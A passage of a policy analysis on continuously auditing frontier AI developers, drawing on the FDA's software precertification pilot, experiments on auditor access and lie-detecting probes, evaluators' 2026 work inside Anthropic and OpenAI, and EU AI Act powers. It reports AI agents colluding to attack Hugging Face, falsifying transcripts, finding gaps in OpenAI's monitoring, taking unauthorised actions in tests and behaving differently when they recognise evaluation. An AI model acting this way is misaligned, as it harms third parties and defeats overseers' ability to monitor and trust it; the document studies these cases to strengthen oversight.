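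In-person appraisals went considerably deeper than remote ones, but the FDA still found remote appraisals valuable. A regulator could therefore review data remotely most of the time and save its visits for questions that came up in the data.

The companies liked the experience. RAPS quotes a quality director at Boston Scientific, a device maker, who called the programme "fabulous". It also quotes a manager at the data company BetterOmics, who said that staff from several teams had answered questions directly, whereas in his other dealings with the FDA a quality lead had answered most of them. O'Leary recalled that some companies had expected an inspection and found a discussion. Talking directly with engineers helps an appraiser. The praise is weaker evidence that the appraisals were rigorous, because these companies had volunteered and stood to gain faster approvals.

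### Why the appraisals could not replace product review

The FDA began the early appraisals without fixed criteria or indicators because it didn't want to constrain the method too soon. That was reasonable for exploration, but the results were less specific than a regulator would need for a decision. The agency concluded that it would have to define in advance what an appraisal covers and train dedicated teams to conduct appraisals consistently.

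Results were also hard to compare across companies. Many of the 250 indicators overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. For example, one indicator divides a product's critical defects by all its reported defects. A company with 10 critical defects out of 100 has a rate of 10%. If it starts to log 100 trivial defects it previously ignored, the rate falls to 5%, although the product still has the same 10 critical defects. A second company might report 2% only because it defines "critical" more narrowly. A regulator therefore can't use these rates to rank the two companies, though each rate may help that company's own managers.

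Early reports on whether appraisals could shorten product reviews were encouraging. The FDA's *Software Precertification Program 2019 Mid-Year Update* (2019) reported that reviewers generally said they could reach a decision from the appraisal summary and the shortened application. Shuren (2019), the head of the agency's device centre, also reported encouraging results in his presentation *U.S. FDA Update*, but added that firm conclusions would require more appraisals. A year later, the FDA reported that reviewers differed in which hidden parts of an application they needed to see.

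The final report raises more doubts about the summaries. Reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company was precertified, if they weren't expected to look further, or a detailed account that they could examine. A summary with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that writing the detailed account could be as much work as preparing the documents it was meant to replace.

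The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity review for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet even identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company can test its code carefully, fix defects quickly and still build a product on a medical idea that doesn't work. However, the agency thought appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones focus on clinical performance, security and other device-specific matters.

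In the pilot, the FDA showed that officials can repeatedly gather useful evidence about a company's practices. However, it published no figures on whether two teams appraising the same company would reach the same finding, or on whether companies that did well in appraisals later had fewer faulty products. A regulator could answer the first question fairly cheaply by sending two teams separately to the same few companies.

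The second is much harder with so few companies. Suppose appraisers correctly identify five strong companies, each with a 5% chance of a serious product fault in a given year, and four weak ones, each with a 20% chance. If the faults are independent, the chance that no company has a serious fault that year is 0.95⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 32%. The weak group would have more companies with faults than the strong group in only about half of years. One year of results could therefore easily make an accurate appraisal look useless.

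### The legal obstacles

The FDA ran the pilot under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. It had acknowledged in its 2019 working model that the full programme might need new laws. Three legal limits caused most of the pilot's problems.

The FDA couldn't require participants to provide more than existing law already required. They volunteered a lot of extra information, but each could choose what to provide and in what form, which probably made the results harder to compare.

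Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations. The FDA cites this rule when explaining why its test had only nine participants. The rule is especially a problem for continuous audit, because an agency can't easily compare companies unless it asks them the same questions, and it needs approval to do that with ten or more.

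**Dependence on one approval route.** The FDA limited the formal programme to its De Novo route, which is for new types of low- and moderate-risk device. Few of the nine companies' products qualified, so the FDA could not test its method on many devices. Approval by this route also creates rules for a whole type of device, so the FDA could not confine these rules to volunteers. The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a companion document on the pilot's legal basis, explains that the rules could include parts of the appraisal or a duty to collect data after sale. If a pilot company won approval for the first app of its kind for treating migraine, on condition that it report performance data every quarter, a competitor that later sold an equivalent app would have to meet the same condition, even if it had never joined the pilot.

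In October 2018, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, raised the legal problem in a 12-page letter to the FDA with more than two dozen questions (Mulero, *Senators Urge FDA to Clarify Intentions for Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*, 2018). They supported modernising the rules for digital devices but insisted that any changes comply with current law and "do not compromise public safety" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices*, 2018). They objected that the pilot relied on development standards and data collected after sale to shorten or even eliminate review before sale, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, and asked which laws allowed it.

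The FDA replied in June 2019, but the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) said that the senators still doubted the safety of the plan and the agency's authority to run the pilot. Their second letter asked 18 questions, including whether De Novo was a suitable legal basis. The final report largely supports their doubts. The FDA found that the programme wasn't practical under current law and that many devices still needed product review.

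Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, had also warned the agency about its authority. In Al-Faruque's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (2022), he says the FDA wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was unworkable. He also feared the agency would now ask Congress for "unbridled power". The final report called for new legislation without saying what the law should contain, so critics had little to judge on this point.

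Al-Faruque adds that appraisals favour established companies, which have more data to show. The FDA had designed Level 1 partly to avoid this, but a newcomer would still have had fewer privileges than a company with a long record.

### What the FDA does instead

Since the pilot, the agency has relied on narrower tools that fit existing law. The most important is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make product changes that the FDA has approved in advance, without a new application each time. The plan must describe the changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*).

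Suppose a company wants to retrain its pneumonia-detection software every six months on newer X-rays. Its plan might require each new version to catch at least 90% of cases and wrongly flag at most 10% of other patients when tested on X-rays that the company didn't use for training. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals. If the company wanted the software to detect lung cancer too, it would have to apply again.

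These plans keep part of the pilot's original purpose, since one decision can cover a series of versions. Thompson preferred this approach to precertification because much of it was already lawful. But the FDA approves a way of changing one product and makes no general judgement about the company. The approach also depends on somebody noticing when an approved change works badly in practice. Hospitals and developers share this work, and Lee and colleagues warn that hospitals differ widely in their ability to do it.

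In some cases, section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to do such monitoring by collecting and analysing data about a device already on sale. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute think tank, reports that the FDA considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. A section 522 order also concerns a device, so the FDA can't use it to examine the rest of the company.

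Coleman and Pencina would add voluntary monitoring by manufacturers and hospitals. For some devices, they suggest repeating the manufacturer's original tests at intervals that grow longer while the results stay stable. This would save money and catch unstable products early. Repeating the same tests would be riskier with a frontier model, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them.

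The FDA's draft agreement with the device industry, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, suggests that the agency will continue on its present path. It sets out what the FDA would do with the fees that companies pay for product reviews. Under the section on digital health, the FDA would build more expertise in AI, train reviewers, support the review of change plans, and let companies try new approaches through pilots or supervised trials called "sandboxes". The section doesn't mention bringing back organisational appraisals. It does call for a balance between evidence from before and after approval, but another section restricts the fee money for real-world evidence to uses that support product applications, so the money wouldn't pay for using such evidence to monitor companies after approval.

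### What carries over to frontier developers

The finding about indicators probably applies best to frontier developers, because they also write software, release it often and keep detailed logs. An auditor could adapt several of the FDA's measures. The adaptations below are illustrations, and each could mislead.

| Indicator in the FDA's collection | Possible version for a frontier developer | How it could mislead |
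|---|---|---|
| Share of resolved defects that staff don't have to reopen | Share of repaired safeguards that don't fail again | The company may log only easy repairs |
| Share of old tests that fail after an update | Share of known tricks for getting past safeguards that work again after an update | The developer may have trained the model on those tricks |
| Time to restore service after a failed release | Time to restrict a model after staff discover dangerous behaviour | It leaves out behaviour that nobody discovers |
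| Number of rollbacks | Number of times the company withdraws a model or permission | A low number may mean few faults or a reluctance to act |

In the pilot, the FDA started appraising companies before it had fixed criteria or the power to demand comparable data, and it never fully overcame either problem. A regulator of frontier developers could explore for a year, but it should then settle on a short list of indicators, define each one precisely, and have the legal power to collect them from every company. This would be easier with only about five developers, but the Paperwork Reduction Act might still apply, because its regulations presume that a request to most of an industry meets the Act's threshold of ten respondents.

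An auditor would still have to test models as well as practices. If a good appraisal couldn't replace a clinical review of moderate-risk medical software, it is unlikely to show by itself that a frontier model won't help someone make a biological weapon. Medical software has a stated purpose, and reviewers can compare its answers with patients' diagnoses, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, and its worst failures may never have happened before. Change plans would also work poorly for frontier models. A company can say in advance that it will retrain a pneumonia detector on newer X-rays, but a frontier developer often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do.

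Copying the pilot's cooperative style would be risky because it let a medical software company choose which business unit the FDA appraised. A frontier developer with the same choice could put forward the team that runs its public chatbot and leave out the AI agents working inside the company, where METR's employee found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring. The regulator would have to set the scope of each appraisal itself and include internal systems.

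Finally, the FDA could offer companies a shorter review in return for letting it assess their practices. This reward was valuable because the companies already needed approval to sell many of their products. Where a frontier developer can release a model without regular approval, a regulator has no review to shorten. It would need a law requiring developers to take part, or another reward such as access to government contracts.

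## How much access, data and computing power auditors need

The FDA's appraisers saw mostly what each company chose to show them. An auditor of a frontier developer would need more, but if a law or contract only demanded "full access", the auditor and developer would argue over every request. It is more useful to ask what an auditor must see to answer a particular question, how many tests that takes, and how much computing power the analysis uses. Experiments and on-site reviews from 2026 provide some evidence on all three.

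### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an auditor sends a model questions and sees only its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the calculations inside the model. Intermediate arrangements can show, for example, the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply. Outsiders have mostly tested frontier models through an online interface, as Charnock and colleagues note, sometimes using a version that refuses fewer requests. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

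An auditor of practices also needs evidence that no model can supply.

| Kind of access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Does the model refuse what the developer says it refuses? | Whether the developer ran the tests it reports |
| Internal model data | Do the model's calculations suggest that a reply is dishonest? | Who saw the warning signs and what they did |
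| Documents and logs | Did staff follow the written procedure? | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Live systems | Does a safeguard work today? | Why the team built it that way |
| Staff | Why did a team accept a worrying result? | Whether the explanation is accurate |

Suppose a developer promises that its staff review every serious alert about an AI agent within 24 hours. An auditor can't check this by questioning the model, and a policy document shows only that the promise exists. Logs show how long staff took to review each recorded alert, and sending a harmless test alert through the live system shows whether alerts reach anybody. But only the reviewers can explain how they decide which alerts are serious, which matters because a developer could easily keep its promise by classing very few alerts as serious.

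### Three simulated audits

Auditors and companies usually argue only about access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how access combines with data (the number of queries an auditor can make) and computing power.

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and gives a verdict. For each combination of resources, they trained a probe on some examples and tested it on others, repeating this 64 times. They already knew the right verdicts, so they could measure each audit's quality. Computing power here means the probe's number of parameters, which are the values a network adjusts as it learns.

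| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
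| Least to most access | Yes-or-no decision, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no decision, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries (for each estimate in the fairness audit, for each model in the others) | 4–100 | 1–1,400 | 100–3,000 |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

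A classifier sorts cases into categories, for example, loan applications into approvals and rejections. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.

For the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked a person's group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups alike and others for treating them differently, which produced a wide range of fairness gaps. The gap is

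Δ = |average decision for group 1 − average decision for group 0|.

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates, Δ, is 0.15. More queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while extra access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a difference in the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough answers can measure it without looking inside the model. If an auditor sends n queries, half for each group, and the model approves about half of each, the standard error of the measured gap is about 1/√n. That is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. For this measurement, a large number of queries is therefore more useful than white-box access with a limit of 100 queries.

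The manipulation audit simulates a dishonest developer. When the auditor asks about one case, the developer returns the model's answer to a very similar case that got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Early layers probably help because they contain details of the question that later layers discard. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little benefit, and larger probes rarely helped.

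Even with every layer visible, the average score was only about 0.7, though probes with more queries did better. An auditor could treat such a result as a reason to investigate a company but shouldn't accuse it on that basis.

For lie detection, the researchers used existing transcripts from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, language models whose weights are public. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. A false reply counted as a lie if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

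Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The benefit of access also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with too little access.

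Most worryingly, the probes did much worse on new kinds of lies, such as a model pretending not to know something when the user says they want to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit the lies they were trained on too closely. An auditor with deep access and an excellent test score could therefore still miss important lies.

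### When one resource can replace another

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. An auditor can swap one combination of these for another that gives the same quality. Goyal and colleagues plot combinations of equal quality as contour lines.

In the lie detection audit, probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, but the best score, 0.98, required both more data and access to hidden layers. With Mistral, however, enough data did make up for the missing layers. In the manipulation audit, no number of yes-or-no decisions could replace deeper access.

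Auditors and companies can therefore negotiate. A developer that refuses to show a model's internals could offer more queries instead, and that exchange would suit a fairness audit. But the developer shouldn't choose the substitute, because a dishonest company would offer unlimited queries to an auditor who suspected it of falsifying the answers. Goyal and colleagues want rules to set access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

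The exact rates at which access, data and computing power substitute for one another won't carry over to real audits. Goyal and colleagues had complete access and an answer key, whereas an auditor of a frontier model rarely knows which replies are lies. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs, which nobody could identify without that key. The small classifiers are far simpler than any commercial chatbot, and the language models were tested on only one benchmark. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what those resources can achieve.

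The findings on computing power are the easiest to misuse. More computing power helped little in two of these simulated audits, but that is a poor argument for giving a real auditor a small budget. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle, and its size doesn't indicate how much computing power an auditor would need to run the audited model or search its logs. The experiments also tested only models, not developers' practices. The researchers say their method could cover documents and logs, but they haven't yet tried this.

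### What evaluators saw inside two companies

Evaluators' work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 gives a more practical idea of what auditors need. METR (2026) describes how one of its employees tested Anthropic's monitoring in March. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the Hugging Face break-in. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

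| | Anthropic's monitoring | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who came | One person from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | One from METR, one from Redwood Research |
| When and how long | Three weeks, reported in March | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| What they could see | Relevant internal systems and information, with staff to answer questions | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged | Code, internal documents, and the monitor's instructions and settings |
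| Main limits | Covered only some of the monitoring and security systems | No queries to the main model, and no direct access to OpenAI's data | Did not cover changes then under way |
| Who got the results | Anthropic got 26 pages, and some METR staff got a redacted copy | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI got 61 pages, and the public a redacted account |

At Anthropic, METR's employee found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model. Anthropic received the employee's full report, but even METR's other staff saw at most a redacted version, so they could do little to check their colleague's reasoning.

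The reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring, who interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, found gaps in what it covered and ways for an agent to avoid or defeat it. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, a figure nobody could have produced by questioning a chatbot. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the repairs. For at least one gap, they also couldn't tell whether any agent had used it. A continuous audit would require access to old logs to learn whether a fault had done harm, and a return visit to test the repair.

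### The limits of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in July 2026 when agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
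- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI added the last of these. The agreement excluded five questions: whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident on the same day as the evaluators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The evaluators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They investigated the agents' actions in detail, but the agreement excluded most questions about the company's practices.

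OpenAI said it had shut down, encrypted and restricted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, which was to repeat the task with one detail changed and see whether the model still misbehaved. A regulator could require companies to keep a model involved in a serious incident in a secure form that investigators can query.

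On the first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which were already in the first set. The evaluators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor can compare two sets of records in this way to find omissions that neither set would reveal alone.

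Complete logs may still be wrong. The evaluators estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They found no large or subtle falsification but couldn't rule it out. Auditors who rely on logs therefore have to ask who or what could have changed them.

### How much data and computing power a real investigation used

OpenAI gave the three evaluators free credits for its models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If, for illustration, the average was five million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years of full-time work to read them all.

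OpenAI first let the evaluators process 40 million tokens a minute, and later 400 million. In this illustration, one pass through the transcripts would take 2 hours and 42 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. An investigation needs many passes, because auditors find new questions to ask after each one. On a two-day visit, the processing limit could restrict an auditor as much as a refusal to hand over files.

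The evaluators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, mainly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One draft chart left out a large amount of data that an agent had missed. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries could make misconduct look milder than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

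An auditor should therefore be able to use a model that the audited company didn't build. Sending confidential transcripts to a competitor would create a new risk, but the auditor could avoid this by running an open-weight model on isolated computers inside the company. People would still have to check a sample of the model's conclusions against the original transcripts.

An auditor's request for data can be useful even before the auditor reads any of it. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case while assembling material for METR, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that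 the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

The first search missed the fourth case because it covered too few places, so reading the same 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it. An auditor should ask for a list of all existing records before agreeing to a sample.

### What a document review can confirm

Reviewing documents takes far fewer resources than working inside a company. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report on its own models, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

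Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, based on claims such as that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

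The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which public readers could not have discovered for themselves.

A reviewer can judge from documents whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether the company left evidence out or whether a safeguard described in the report works. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 using non-public evidence as well as published tests. Access to non-public evidence reduces this problem, although Anthropic still chose what to share.

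In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the August report with much deeper access, drawing on the private version and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. This challenged the company's judgement more specifically than the October reviewers did. However, the two reviews concern different risks, so the difference doesn't show how much the extra access contributed.

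### Models that behave differently when tested

Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that AI models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Auditors' usual assumption that a system behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use can therefore be false. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains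 the improvement. Auditors can't settle this by counting bad runs, because both explanations predict fewer of them.

Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 43 runs. If it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time in such situations. Now suppose it recognises the test in 34 of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other nine runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit for that case rises to about 28%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor learns nothing from extra runs about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

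If a model can recognize tests, the auditor needs other kinds of access. The model's raw reasoning may mention that a task looks artificial, but a model can also recognize a test without writing that down. Internal data might show directly that the model recognized the test, but the experiments on new kinds of lies suggest that a detector trained on familiar cases could miss unfamiliar ones. Logs of real work are probably the best comparison, because they show what the model did outside tests. Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI takes this approach, covering models in training, in tests and in use inside the company.

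A model that treats its situation as a test, correctly or not, may look either safer or more dangerous than it would in ordinary use. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A model that treats a test as a game may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so an auditor who ignores this possibility could overstate the danger as well as understate it.

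### Protecting trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers worry that auditors will expose their training methods, their users' conversations or weaknesses that attackers could use. Restricting auditors to black-box access doesn't remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary online access to extract training data from a model, copy its abilities or get past its safeguards.

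Other businesses regularly show confidential material to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, prospective buyers of a company, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers (people hired to break into a company's computers). They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Evaluators who work on site see more secrets, some by accident, but those secrets are also easier to guard. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping evaluators away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take with them. Constantin reports that the evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring were escorted and worked on company devices that never left the building. The programme OpenAI announced in November includes a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

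Each of these protections can also get in the auditor's way.

| Protection | What it prevents | How it can hinder an audit | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Copying or photographing files | The supervisor learns what interests the auditor | The supervisor watches for copying but can't see the screen |
| Company-owned device | Files leaving the building | The company could read the auditor's notes | Encrypted notes that stay on site but that only the auditor can open |
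| Read-only access | Accidental or deliberate changes | The auditor can't test a safeguard by trying to break it | An isolated copy of the system for tests |
| Logging of every file opened | Leaks that nobody can trace | The company can follow the investigation and prepare | A third party keeps the log and opens it only after a suspected leak |

The remedies matter most when an auditor suspects deliberate concealment, because a dishonest company could use the auditor's notes to alter or hide evidence before the next request.

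Users' privacy is easier to protect than trade secrets, because an auditor of practices rarely needs to know who someone is. A developer could remove names and addresses from conversations and provide a random sample. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face investigation shows the weakness of relying on summaries alone, so at least one vetted member of the audit team should be able to compare some of them with the originals.

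Even when auditors can examine confidential evidence securely on site, they may not be able to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

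Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a report that sped up its competitors could increase the risks METR was trying to measure. But the redactions left readers unable to check most of the conclusions. A regulator entitled to the unredacted report could check them without making the evidence public.

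## What EU and UK law allow regulators to do

Evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 only because the companies let them in. A regulator needs legal powers to get similar evidence from an unwilling company, and a continuous audit requires at least eight such powers. The table compares them with the powers over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act and its procedural rules.

| Power | Why a continuous audit needs it | What EU law provides |
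|---|---|---|
| Standing right to information | To follow trends without waiting for an incident | Largely. Officials may ask at any time, but each request needs its own stated purpose |
| Duties to keep records | So that evidence exists when the auditor asks for it | Yes, for each model's technical documentation |
| Access to models | To test what the developer claims | Yes, up to the level that employees have |
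| Entry to premises and interviews | To see how staff work and ask why they made a decision | Not under the rules on models |
| Repeated tests without new suspicion | To catch changes that nobody reported | Probably, for the most capable models |
| Orders to fix or stop | So that findings lead to repairs | Yes, for models on the market |
| Penalties | To make refusal costly | Fines, but no workable daily penalty |
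| Protection of secrets | To make it safer for companies to share evidence | Yes |

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. As Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The powers therefore reach the frontier developers in California.

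### Asking for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand the documents that a developer has to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach, but it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

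Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep an up-to-date technical file on each model, including how they trained and tested it. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

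Article 91 does not stop the AI Office from repeating a request, so it could, for example, ask OpenAI every quarter what share of its agents' activity it monitors. *Article 89*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, supports this by authorising the AI Office to monitor whether developers comply with the Act and with approved codes of practice. But the AI Office must connect each question to compliance with the Act, whereas a bank examiner can ask about almost anything that looks odd.

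The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let it decide the method and duration when a developer shares information through a live connection. The rules probably don't create a separate right to demand a live feed. The Commission would have to justify the feed under Article 91 as necessary for assessing compliance, which would be easier for a feed lasting six weeks after an incident than for an indefinite one.

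### What officials must show before they test a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. If the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, it may check whether the developer complies with the Act. For a model with systemic risk, it may also investigate that risk directly. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

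Officials can use either ground without suspecting wrongdoing, and a continuous audit needs powers of that kind. The AI Office could test in January whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and test an updated version in April because the risk might have changed. Each request for access must state its purpose and reasons, so each evaluation is legally a separate case. A series of evaluations could still come close to continuous scrutiny, unless a court decided that the repetition was disproportionate.

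A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* gives the threshold as a simple majority, so more than half the members would normally have to agree. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Officials don't have to act on an alert, and they can start an evaluation without one.

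Under the Act, the Commission's power to request access covers online interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The procedural rules specify that officials may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have.

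Two of the Commission's powers would help an auditor who distrusts the developer. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what officials are testing, and it can set a minimum speed for the model's responses.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked for explicit access to model versions without safeguards. The final rules don't mention such versions, but employee-level access would presumably include any that staff use. Uuk also wanted rules on how long evaluations should last. The final rules don't specify this, so the Commission can choose a long evaluation or a hurried one.

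### Why inspectors cannot simply turn up

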